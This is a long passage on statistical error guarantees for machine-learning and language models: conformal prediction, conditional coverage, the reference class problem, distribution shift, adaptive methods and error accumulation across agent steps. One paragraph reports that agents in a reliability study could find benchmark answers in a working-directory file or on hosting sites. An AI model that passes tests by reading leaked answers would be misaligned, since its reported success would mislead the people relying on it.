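One objection to the third premise is that text is made of discrete characters, so the questions put to a language model don't form a continuum, and any particular question has some chance of appearing in the sample.

Vovk allows for this exception. If a question recurs often enough, a method that uses only its labelled copies can give a narrow set with valid coverage for that question. But the question has to recur in practice. If it has probability p of coming up in each of n labelled cases, the data from the two worlds differ only if the sample includes it, and the probability of that is at most np. By Tibshirani and colleagues' argument, the prediction set must then take up at least 95 percent − np of the range. For a question that comes up in one in a million cases, with 1,000 labelled cases, the minimum is 94.9 percent.

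Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, work out how much repetition is enough for a related task, estimating the average answer to a question. If the "answer" is 1 when a model errs and 0 when it doesn't, this average is the model's error probability on that question. They ask for an interval that contains the average for 95 percent of questions. What matters is the effective number of distinct questions, M, meaning how many it takes to account for most of what users ask. If M is much larger than n², the intervals can't shrink below a fixed width. If it is much smaller, they can shrink roughly in proportion to

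M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

The threshold is n² for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday. A sample of n cases contains about n²/2 pairs, so repeats appear long before the sample has covered every question. Lee and Barber's method starts with a guess at each question's average, uses the repeated questions to measure how far off such guesses tend to be, and gives every question the same margin.

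With 10,000 labelled cases, n² is 100 million. Leaving out constants, the formula gives a width of 0.1 for 10,000 distinct questions and 0.32 for a million. A useful bound is therefore possible for a help desk that mostly receives a few thousand standard questions. A tax question that combines ten details with ten possibilities each has 10 billion versions, which is far too many for a useful bound unless clients' situations are concentrated on a small fraction of them. Lee and Barber note that this kind of concentration is common in real data. They also prove that knowing how often each question comes up doesn't lower the limit, so a company can't lower it by collecting millions of unlabelled questions.

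For factual questions, the exception has little practical value. If a question has one right answer, a labelled copy of it already contains the answer, so the user can look it up.

### Choosing groups in advance

A more practical response is to weaken the fourth premise and guarantee coverage only for groups on a list. The simplest version splits the cases into groups that don't overlap and runs split conformal prediction separately in each. Lei and Wasserman call this local validity. It is achievable because a group, unlike a single question, has a positive probability, so the sample can contain many examples of it. In Vovk's more general version, groups can also depend on the correct answer. For the mole classifier, a threshold based only on malignant examples ensures that the sets for at least 95 percent of malignant moles include "malignant". This is usually more important than average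 coverage over all moles.

Each group needs at least 19 labelled repairs for a finite interval at 95 percent. Dividing 1,000 labelled repairs equally into ten groups gives 100 per group, which is enough, but dividing them into a hundred groups gives only 10 per group. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) makes the same point about fine partitions in general.

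Real groups often overlap, as trusts and clients with foreign property do. Barber and colleagues deal with this by calculating a threshold for every group and giving each case the most cautious one that applies to it, which can make the sets much wider than necessary. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, do better by giving each group an adjustment and adding up the adjustments of all the groups a case belongs to. They fit the adjustments so that the right share of labelled scores in every group falls below the threshold. The fit includes the new case with a trial score, much as split conformal prediction counts the new case among the n + 1. For a list of groups, the result is

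95% ≤ coverage in group G ≤ 95% + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × share of cases in G).

The lower limit is the guarantee, and the upper limit bounds how overcautious the method can be. With 20 groups, 9,999 labelled cases and a group that makes up 10 percent of them, coverage for that group exceeds the target by at most 2 percentage points. With 999 labelled cases, the formula allows an excess of 20 points, so the sets for that group might be far too wide. A randomised version of the method has exactly 95 percent coverage in every group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on the answer as well as the question.

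Gibbs and colleagues also describe what lies between one average and a guarantee for every question. Conditional coverage at every question is equivalent to the requirement that

E[f(X) × (C − 0.95)] = 0 for every function f,

where X is the question and C is 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A constant f gives marginal coverage, and an f that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage for that group. Their method satisfies the requirement exactly for combinations of a finite list of functions. For richer families, it can only estimate how far the coverage is from 95 percent.

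A collection of groups can be too complex for the available data even when it looks modest. Suppose a developer represents each question by d numbers and wants coverage in every neighbourhood, around any question, that contains at least 10 percent of cases. Barber and colleagues show that if d is at least 2n + 1, where n is the sample size, a slightly stronger form of this guarantee requires intervals as wide as those needed to protect every possible group of that size. Some language models represent text by 4,096 numbers, which exceeds the threshold of 4,001 for a sample of 2,000. When the collection of groups is simple relative to the sample size, their method can give intervals close to the best its design allows.

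Multicalibration applies the same idea to stated probabilities. A predictor is multicalibrated if its probabilities match frequencies within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that this is feasible for any collection of large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), the groups can be topics such as medicine or biology. If medicine is a group, a stated risk of hallucination is right on average over medical questions, but it may be wrong for questions about rare drugs if those questions are not also a group.

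Developers have begun to apply group guarantees to text. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines factuality scores from several models and calibrates separately for each group. Rubashevskii and colleagues object that an earlier method by Cherian and colleagues depended on predefined groups and hand-crafted features, so they adapt the threshold using learned features. Ye and colleagues build on Gibbs and colleagues' method because an average guarantee can be too cautious on easy prompts and too lax on hard ones. Learned features remove the need to specify features by hand, but the guarantee still doesn't hold for each individual prompt.

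### If similar questions have similar errors

The first premise, which rules out any assumption about the world, may seem too strict. Roofs that look similar in photographs usually have similar repair costs, and the second world in the proof, where one photograph is unlike all its neighbours, looks contrived. An insurer could assume that the distribution of the network's errors changes only gradually as the photographs change, and set the interval for a new roof using the labelled roofs most like it.

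Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, analyse a method of this kind. It picks a random centre near the new question and gives weight only to labelled cases within a distance h of that centre, which preserves the usual marginal guarantee. They also bound the gap between the actual coverage at a question and the target. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the bound is

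h^β + 1/√(n·p·h^d).

Here n is the number of labelled cases, d is the number of coordinates that describe a question, and p is a lower limit on how densely the questions are spread. The exponent β, at most 1, describes how smoothly the errors vary. The first term comes from using cases that differ from the new one, and the second from having few cases nearby. A larger h raises the first term and lowers the second. With the best h, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β + d)), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 2^(2 + d/β) times as many labelled cases. For the most favourable β, which is 1, this gives:

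| Coordinates per question | Labelled cases needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times |
| 2 | 16 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times |
| 100 | 5 × 10³⁰ times |

Smoothness is therefore useful for a network with a few physical inputs, such as one that estimates a power plant's output from four readings, and nearly useless for raw text or images. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) develops a localised method for smooth problems with few dimensions but keeps the average guarantee as its main framework, partly because that guarantee also works for high-dimensional and unstructured inputs.

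The assumption may also be false. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether 7,919 is prime and "yes" again for 7,917. The first answer is right, but the second is wrong because 7,917 is 3 × 2,639. The questions differ by a single digit, so they would be close under almost any measure of text similarity.

A sample can't determine how smooth the errors are, either. Lee and Barber cite statistical results showing that an analyst who knows β can build narrow intervals for the average answer at each question, but that no method can do as well when β is unknown. Someone has to supply β from knowledge of the problem. The lower limit p is also an assumption, and it excludes regions where questions are arbitrarily rare, which may be where a user most wants a bound.

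A better score can remove part of the gap in conditional coverage. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides that gap into three parts: error in learning the score, error from the finite labelled sample, and a mismatch that remains because one threshold doesn't suit every question. If the network also estimates the uncertainty of each answer perfectly, the same threshold suits every question and the mismatch disappears. Conrad and colleagues prove a version of this for learned scores, in which the error in the learned score replaces the h^β term. But their theorem requires a bound on that error at every question, and bounding a network's error question by question is the original problem.

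Lee and Ren keep the first premise and change the target. They treat the miss rate as a function of the question, average it over small neighbourhoods, and control the overall size of the result, for example through its root mean square. This penalises concentrated failures. If the root-mean-square miss rate is at most 5 percent, no more than 1 percent of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 50 percent or more, whereas a 5 percent limit on the average alone would allow up to 10 percent. Their method needs no assumptions about the distribution, but a neighbourhood that contains both 7,919 and 7,917 can still have an acceptable miss rate while one of the two answers is wrong.

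### When the chance of error is 0 or 1

If the model always gives the same output for the same question, its chance of error on each question is either 0 or 1, such as 0 for 7,919 and 1 for 7,917. If it is right about 95 percent of four-digit numbers, that figure describes its accuracy over the whole set, and it does not have a 5 percent chance of error on any one of them.

Likewise, once the developer has fixed the network and the threshold, the prediction set for a factual question either contains the right answer or doesn't. Marginal coverage of 95 percent then means that coverage is 100 percent for 95 percent of questions and zero for the rest. The extreme case that Colombo's bound allows is therefore the normal one for factual questions, and a fixed method with at least 95 percent coverage on every question would have to include the right answer every time.

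A model that samples its words might call 7,917 prime in 70 percent of its attempts. The number is not prime, so before the model answers, its chance of error on this question is 70 percent. Anyone who knew the right answer could measure that chance by asking repeatedly. But once the model has given an answer, that answer is either right or wrong.

The user can still state a degree of belief, as a metrologist does for an end gauge. That degree depends on what the user knows. Someone who has added up the digits of 7,917, and so knows that it is divisible by 3, should state a different degree of belief from someone who hasn't.

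### The reference class problem

This difficulty is an instance of the reference class problem, which philosophers have long discussed. To give a probability for a single event, someone has to place it in a class of similar events, and most events belong to many classes with different frequencies.

The accountant from an earlier section faces this problem when a client asks about a trust with foreign property. All 5 errors in the labelled sample were about trusts. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 accepted answers were about foreign property, and 8 of those 60 were about trusts that own foreign property.

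| Class | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tax questions | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Trusts | 100 | 5 | 5% | about 10% |
| Foreign property | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| Trusts with foreign property | 8 | 0 | 0% | 31% |

Every row is correct, and the client's question belongs to all four classes. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* discusses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class that has suitable statistics. The last row is the narrowest, but eight answers are too few to be suitable. Without that row, the rule doesn't determine whether to use the class for trusts or the one for foreign property, since neither contains the other.

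Switching to a different theory of probability doesn't remove the reference class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) describes an argument by Alan Hájek that practically every interpretation of probability has its own version of it. The paper also distinguishes the metaphysical question of whether a correct class exists from the epistemic question of how anyone could find it. The epistemic question would remain even if philosophers settled the metaphysical one.

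Data can still refute some claims. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that although nobody can measure an individual probability, enough data lets us measure the average over a large class and compare it with a model's predictions. If a model states an error risk of 0.5 percent for every tax question, 5 errors in 100 answers about trusts are strong evidence against it. A model that passes such tests for many classes is more credible, but its figure for one client may still be wrong.

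Calibration within groups doesn't determine which reference class to use either. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that supporters of calibration within groups can't appeal to a solution of the reference class problem, because anyone who had one could look up the frequency in the right class and wouldn't need calibration within groups to make a score meaningful.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem, because users can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. That works for an insurer that pays for thousands of roofs, because it cares about the total and can use the class of all its repairs. It also works for an accounting firm that wants to know how many of next month's answers about trusts will need correcting. The client with one trust has no such total,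 so the choice between the rows of the table depends on judging whether foreign property makes a trust question easier or harder for the model.

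## How deployment breaks the distributional assumptions

Claims about error based on a labelled sample apply to new cases only if the new cases resemble the sample. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the labelled sample and that of the cases seen in deployment. Depending on what has changed, it can break calibration, a bound on selective error, or marginal coverage.

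### Eight kinds of shift

The table gives one example of each common kind. The figures for the model update come from an experiment in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026). The other figures follow from invented cases.

| What changes | Example | Promise that fails | Labelled sample | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (covariate shift) | Half of the accountant's accepted questions concern trusts, up from a tenth | Selective error | 0.5% | 2.5% |
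| Frequencies of answers (label shift) | The mole classifier moves to a clinic where 50% of moles are malignant, up from 5% | Calibration: share malignant among moles with a stated risk of 20% | 20% | 83% |
| Facts (concept drift) | Timber prices add $500 to every roof repair | Marginal coverage | 95% | 63% |
| Range of possible answers | 8% of photographs show an infection, but the only labels are "benign" and "malignant" | Marginal coverage | 95% | 87% |
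| Which cases users send | Adjusters price 80 of 100 roofs themselves and send the network the other 20, which include 4 of its 5 misses | Marginal coverage | 95% | 80% |
| Intentions (adversaries) | A claimant photographs a roof 20 times and submits the picture with the highest estimate | Marginal coverage: chance that the whole interval is too high | 2.5% | 40% |
| The model | A developer compresses a language model and lowers its temperature | Marginal coverage | 90% | 64% |
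| The world, in response to the model | A navigation app's advice draws traffic that adds 4 minutes to trips it predicts to within 6 minutes | Marginal coverage | 95% | 74% |

The roof and traffic examples assume normally distributed errors, and the example of the claimant's 20 photographs assumes independent errors. The mole example is calculated from the odds. Where 5 percent of moles are malignant, the odds before anyone looks at a photograph are 1 to 19. A calibrated risk of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, so the photograph has multiplied the odds by 4.75. At the new clinic the starting odds are even, so the same photograph should give odds of 4.75 to 1, or a risk of 83 percent.

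These kinds of shift differ in how much of the labelled sample remains useful. Under covariate shift, each question still has the same answer, so the old labels are right, but the sample contains the questions in the wrong proportions. Under label shift, malignant moles look the same as before but are more common. A conformal threshold based only on malignant examples therefore keeps its coverage of malignant moles, even though the model's stated probabilities are wrong.

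Concept drift is worse because the correct answers change while the questions stay the same. After a tax allowance changes, a client asks about it in the same words as last year, and the model gives the old answer just as confidently. All three promises can fail without any sign in the inputs.

Selecting hard cases can look like covariate shift, but it can also change the outcomes that go with a given input. If an adjuster sends the network a photograph of a roof because the attic smells of rot, the photograph may be identical to that of a sound roof, but the repair will cost more. The photograph doesn't show why the adjuster sent it, so correcting for the mix of photographs doesn't help. Feedback is another problem, because a sample collected before a navigation app launches can't include the traffic jams that the app will cause. An adversary looks for cases where the network fails instead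 of drawing them from a distribution.

### Measured damage to calibration

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made an early large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then altered the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) over these 80 altered versions.

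| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

A temperature fitted to clean images still improved calibration, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 0.18 on a quarter of the altered CIFAR-10 versions. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The networks' predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar images, which lowers the confidence of the average. However, the averaged predictions also became less well calibrated as the alterations became more severe.

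Correcting a model's calibration on the old distribution can worsen its calibration on the new one. In a test on online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some category values to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113.

### Measured damage to coverage

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether conformal coverage holds when a language model gets questions on a new subject. They used 16 open models and multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, they set the conformal threshold on one subject and measured coverage on the other, with a target of 90 percent. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and for several models more than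 half of the pairs fell short.

Coverage is the share of new scores at or below the threshold, so it can fall by at most the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of the scores. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, reports gaps of 0.68 to 0.96 in the tasks where conformal prediction failed worst. A gap of 0.68 could lower coverage from 95 percent to as little as 27 percent.

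Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the questions the same and changed only how the model ran. They tested eight small language models in twelve configurations, combining three number formats with four temperatures. The deployment configuration always used the most compressed format (4 bits per weight) and the lowest temperature (0.5), while they set the threshold under each of the twelve configurations in turn. The target was again 90 percent.

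| Questions | Same configuration | Other configurations, average | Other configurations, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting text into 14 classes) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth set, with commands for mobile phones, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target.

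Changing the temperature can remove the correct label from a prediction set. Suppose three labels have scores of 4, 2 and 1, the second label is correct, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 7 percent. The correct label gets 23 percent at a temperature of 2, which puts it in the set, but only 1.8 percent at 0.5, which leaves it out. The model's top answer is the same at both temperatures, so an accuracy test would not reveal the change.

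The damage is hard to predict from the size of the change. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the compressed format and averaged over the temperatures in use, worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 was 89 percent for one model and 22 percent for another. They did not test large commercial models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size.

Using the highest of the twelve thresholds restored coverage in nearly all cases, but it made the prediction sets larger. A developer who knows about the update can instead run the old labelled sample through the new configuration and recalculate the threshold. The questions and their correct answers haven't changed, so this doesn't require paying for new labels. But a customer who uses the model over the internet may not know that the vendor has changed it.

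### Agents and rephrased instructions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University have tested how language model agents respond to smaller changes. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), defines twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. An earlier version covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

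Each agent worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also gave the agents five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail 20 percent of the time, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent stated how confident it was that it had succeeded.

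The most accurate agent in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* succeeded 80 percent of the time. Tool failures and changed formats did not lower its accuracy, but it kept only 90 percent of that accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Its error rate would therefore rise from 20 percent to about 28 percent on the same tasks. Across the 15 agents, accuracy on reworded instructions ranged from 76 to 96 percent of the original. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, so accuracy may fall by more or less than this with real users.

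Calibration and sorting did not improve together. The least accurate agent, which succeeded on 17 percent of tasks, had an ECE of 0.64, compared with 0.20 for the most accurate one, but their AUROCs were 0.57 and 0.54, both close to chance. The highest AUROC of any agent was 0.75. Sorting generally improved in newer models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest ones. Withholding low-confidence results would therefore do little to control selective error for many of these agents, even where their average confidence is about right.

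The Princeton group also found that its own test had differed from real use. In the earlier version, agents could find GAIA's answers in a file in their working directory or on websites that host the benchmark. An agent in real use has no such file, so any success that depended on it would not carry over. For the final version, the group removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host the benchmark.

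### Reweighting the labelled sample

If only the mix of questions has changed, the old labels can be reweighted. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each labelled case the weight

w(x) = (probability of question x in use)/(probability of x in the labelled sample).

Suppose the insurer's labelled sample has 80 asphalt roofs and 20 slate roofs, and half of the new claims are for slate. Each asphalt roof gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each slate roof gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is the smallest score that has at least 95 percent of the total weight at or below it. The total includes the new case, with its own weight and an infinite score, for the same reason that the ordinary rule uses n + 1. If the ratio is correct and the relation between questions and answers hasn't changed, this restores the full marginal guarantee.

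The price is a smaller sample in effect. A common rule of thumb for its size is

effective size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size for the 100 roofs is 64. If only one of them had been slate, it would be about 4. A new slate roof would then carry a third of the total weight, placed at an infinite score, so its interval would be unbounded.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five inputs. They created a shift of known form by picking some test cases more often than others. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90 percent coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 percent of cases without the shift and 82.2 percent with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8 percent, though coverage varied more from split to split.

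In practice nobody knows the ratio, but an analyst can estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a 75 percent chance of being new, the odds are 3 to 1, and the input gets a weight of 3. Any constant factor in the weights cancels. On the wing data, estimated weights gave 91.0 percent coverage.

Estimating the ratio is much easier with five inputs than with text. Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible for raw prompts, so they first convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They also replace the new case's weight with the largest weight in the labelled sample, because the new case's own weight would often be so large that the set included every answer. The method raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger, but coverage still fell short for some pairs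 of subjects. It also requires a batch of prompts from the new subject before it can start.

For label shift, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same kind of weights, but calculate them from the frequencies of the answers instead of the questions. The new clinic could correct the mole classifier this way only if someone knew that half of its moles are malignant.

### A bound for other kinds of shift

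Barber and colleagues allow for any kind of shift in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), and subtract a penalty from the guarantee. The analyst chooses weights between 0 and 1 in advance, usually higher for labelled cases that seem more relevant. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the result as

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

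Z is the sequence of labelled cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The total-variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases doesn't change the distribution of the sequence, so the penalty is zero whatever the weights.

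When the cases are independent, the distance after a swap is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose the insurer has 99 past repairs, and the distribution drifts by 0.001 from each repair to the next. The most recent repair then adds at most 0.002 times its weight to the penalty, and the oldest adds at most 0.198 times its weight.

- With equal weights, the penalty is 9.9 points, and a 95 percent target guarantees only 85.1 percent.
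- If each repair gets 97 percent of the weight of the one after it, the penalty falls to 5.5 points and the guarantee rises to 89.5 percent. The effective sample size falls from 99 to about 60.
- At 95 percent instead of 97, the new case would hold just over 5 percent of the total weight, and every interval would be unlimited.

*JAWS* (2022) contrasts the two approaches. Weights based on the density ratio lose no coverage but are valid only for covariate shift, while fixed weights allow for unknown shifts but leave a gap in coverage. Lin and colleagues add that nobody can estimate the distances without the correct answers to the new cases. The figure of 0.001 per repair is therefore an assumption, much like a Type B estimate in metrology. Stating it still gives drift its own line in the budget, so others can dispute the number.

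### Adjusting after every miss

If the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions, the insurer can react to the misses themselves. Gibbs and Candès proposed this in *Adaptive conformal inference under distribution shift* (2021). After each case, the permitted miss rate changes by

new rate = old rate + γ × (5% − miss),

where "miss" is 1 (100 percent) if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls how fast the method reacts. With γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the rate by 1.9 points and a hit raises it by 0.1 points. One miss and 19 hits therefore cancel out.

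The table follows six repairs after a rise in timber prices. The half-widths assume a large labelled sample with normally distributed errors.

| Repair | Permitted miss rate | Half-width | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | $600 | $310 | hit |
| 2 | 5.1% | $597 | $720 | miss |
| 3 | 3.2% | $656 | $690 | miss |
| 4 | 1.3% | $760 | $540 | hit |
| 5 | 1.4% | $752 | $905 | miss |
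| 6 | −0.5% | unlimited | any | hit |

When the permitted rate is zero or less, the interval includes every possible cost, so it can't miss. After the fifth repair, the insurer gets six unlimited intervals in a row before the rate is positive again.

This rule limits the number of misses without any assumption about the data. Adding up all the changes over T repairs gives

final rate = starting rate + γ × (5% × T − number of misses).

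A miss can happen only while the rate is above zero, and each miss lowers the rate by 1.9 percentage points, so the rate never falls below −1.9 percent. The number of misses in T repairs therefore can't exceed 5% × T + (5% + 1.9%)/0.02, or 5% × T + 3.45. In 1,000 repairs, that allows at most 53 misses, even if an adversary picks the roofs.

The guarantee covers only the long-run count of misses, so all of them could still occur on slate roofs. A larger γ makes the widths adapt faster but also fluctuate more.

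The method also needs feedback. A weather forecaster who predicts tomorrow's temperature can check it the next day, but a roofer's final bill may arrive months after the estimate, and many users of a language model never find out whether its answer was right.

### Running tests of exchangeability

An insurer can watch for evidence that the labelled sample no longer applies, instead of adjusting the intervals. One way is to run a continuing test, built as a series of bets that are fair if the data are exchangeable. Each time an actual cost arrives, the insurer ranks the network's error among all the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, the new error has a 10 percent chance of being in the top tenth, however the earlier errors ranked.

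Suppose the insurer starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets on large errors. The money triples if the new error is in the top tenth and otherwise shrinks to 7/9. The bet is fair, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a series of fair bets that starts at $1 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching $100. The insurer can therefore check after every repair and raise the alarm at $100, without the extra false alarms that come from repeating an ordinary test.

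After the $500 rise in timber prices, about half of the new errors would fall in the top tenth of the old errors, and the money would typically reach $100 after about 11 repairs. By then, about four of the 11 intervals would have missed. If the rise came after 100 ordinary repairs, the alarm would take much longer, because the money would usually have shrunk to a tiny fraction of a dollar. Practical versions therefore restart the bets or hold back some of the money.

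The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety, because this bet detects only a rise in large errors. It would miss a shift that moved errors from one kind of roof to another without changing their overall distribution.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal novelty

Waiting for correct answers is slow, so developers would like to spot unfamiliar cases from the inputs alone. In *CP-POL + PPI*, Ngnie proves that this can't be done without structural assumptions when a classifier's labelled data contain only some of the possible labels.

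Suppose the infection in the table looks exactly like a benign mole in photographs, and one clinic's pictures show benign moles while another's show the infection. Any rule that uses only the photograph must flag the same share of pictures at both clinics. If it flags 30 percent, it raises false alarms on 30 percent of the benign moles and misses 70 percent of the infections. The two error rates always add to 100 percent, as they would if the rule flagged pictures at random. More photographs don't help, because they look the same at both clinics.

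If a new infection looks somewhat different from the known ones, a good rule can detect it better than chance, but only by as much as the images differ. Detection therefore depends on the assumption that new cases look different from old ones. Under concept drift this assumption is false by definition, because the inputs stay the same while the correct answers change.

Wang and colleagues rely on a related assumption, that a language model is less certain about questions unlike those in the labelled sample. For each new question, they calculate

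p = (1 + number of labelled questions with at least as much uncertainty)/(n + 1).

If only 2 of 99 labelled questions have at least as much uncertainty as the new one, p is 3/100, and a system that requires p to be at least 5 percent declines to answer. Wang and colleagues report that, with this rule, miss rates stayed within their limits even when the labelled questions came from another academic discipline. However, the system also declines about 5 percent of ordinary questions, and it still answers questions about which the model is confidently wrong.

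Confident errors of this kind are common in some fields. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on genetic sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 classes that the classifiers had never seen. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the answers with at least 90 percent confidence were right.

### How laboratories deal with drift

Metrologists have long dealt with instruments that change. A laboratory recalibrates a scale at regular intervals, chosen from the record of past drift, and allows for further drift in the uncertainty budget. Between calibrations, staff can check the scale by weighing the same reference mass every morning. If a calibration shows that the scale is out of tolerance, the laboratory reviews the results it has issued since the last good check.

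Developers can copy much of this. Asking a model the same reference questions every day would reveal many silent changes to it. It would not reveal a change in tax law, because the reference answers would be out of date too. The thermocouple with a piece of metal inside avoids this problem because the metal's melting point doesn't change.

A scale is also easier to check than a language model because its errors at different weights are related. Someone who has tested it at 1 and 2 kilograms can usually rely on it at 1.5. A correct answer about one legal trust is much weaker evidence about the next, so recalibrating a language model takes a new labelled sample from current work. By the rule of three, an accountant who wants to support a 1 percent error limit every month has to check 300 new answers a month, or 3,600 a year, without finding a mistake. Between checks, the limit depends on an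 assumption about how much the questions, the law and the model can change in a month. A laboratory bases its equivalent assumption on years of calibration records for the same instrument, but developers often replace a language model before it has a comparable record.

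## Adding up errors over many answers and steps

If a model errs on 5 percent of tax questions, an accountant who sends it 1,000 of them should expect 50 errors, whether or not the errors are related. How far the actual number may be from 50 depends on their correlation, which is positive if an error on one answer makes an error on another more likely. For n answers with error rate p and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

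variance of the number of errors = n p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The standard deviation is about 7 if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and about 49 if ρ = 0.05. A correlation this weak would go unnoticed between two answers, but 1,000 answers form almost half a million pairs, and each pair adds a covariance term. Each pair of resistors also added one when a laboratory calibrated all ten against the same standard.

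Correlation like this can come from a shared cause. Suppose the model errs on 3.4 percent of questions in nine months out of ten, and on 19.6 percent in the tenth because clients are asking about a rule it has misread. The average is still 5 percent and the correlation is 0.05, but the accountant will see about 34 errors in most months, about 196 in a bad one, and hardly ever 50. The accountant can't detect this from a single month's labelled sample, because the errors within each month look independent. They have to compare totals across many months.

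A larger batch doesn't help much either. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the error rate never falls below 4.9 percentage points, however many answers the accountant pools. In general, n answers with correlation ρ average out as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers, which is about 20 for the 1,000 here.

### When every step has to be right

In a chain of steps, one error can ruin the final result. If each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, a chain of s steps succeeds with probability pˢ. At 99 percent per step, 100 steps succeed 37 percent of the time. The union bound adds up the steps' 1 percent chances of failure, so here it gives only the trivial limit of 100 percent.

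Correlation between steps can make a chain more reliable. If all the errors occurred in the same 1 percent of attempts, the other 99 percent would get through all 100 steps. An agent may also notice and repair a mistake, so pˢ can underestimate the success rate on tasks that allow corrections.

If a task takes a million steps and allows no errors, a 95 percent chance of completing it requires an error rate of at most about one in 20 million steps. By the rule of three, testing a model directly against that limit would take about 60 million steps without an error.

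### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by combining several unreliable answers at each step. They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves for D disks, or 1,048,575 for 20. In an earlier study that asked for all the moves at once, leading reasoning models rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

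Meyerson and colleagues called a language model separately for every move. In each call, they gave the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. Their program collected answers for each move until one had k more votes than any other.

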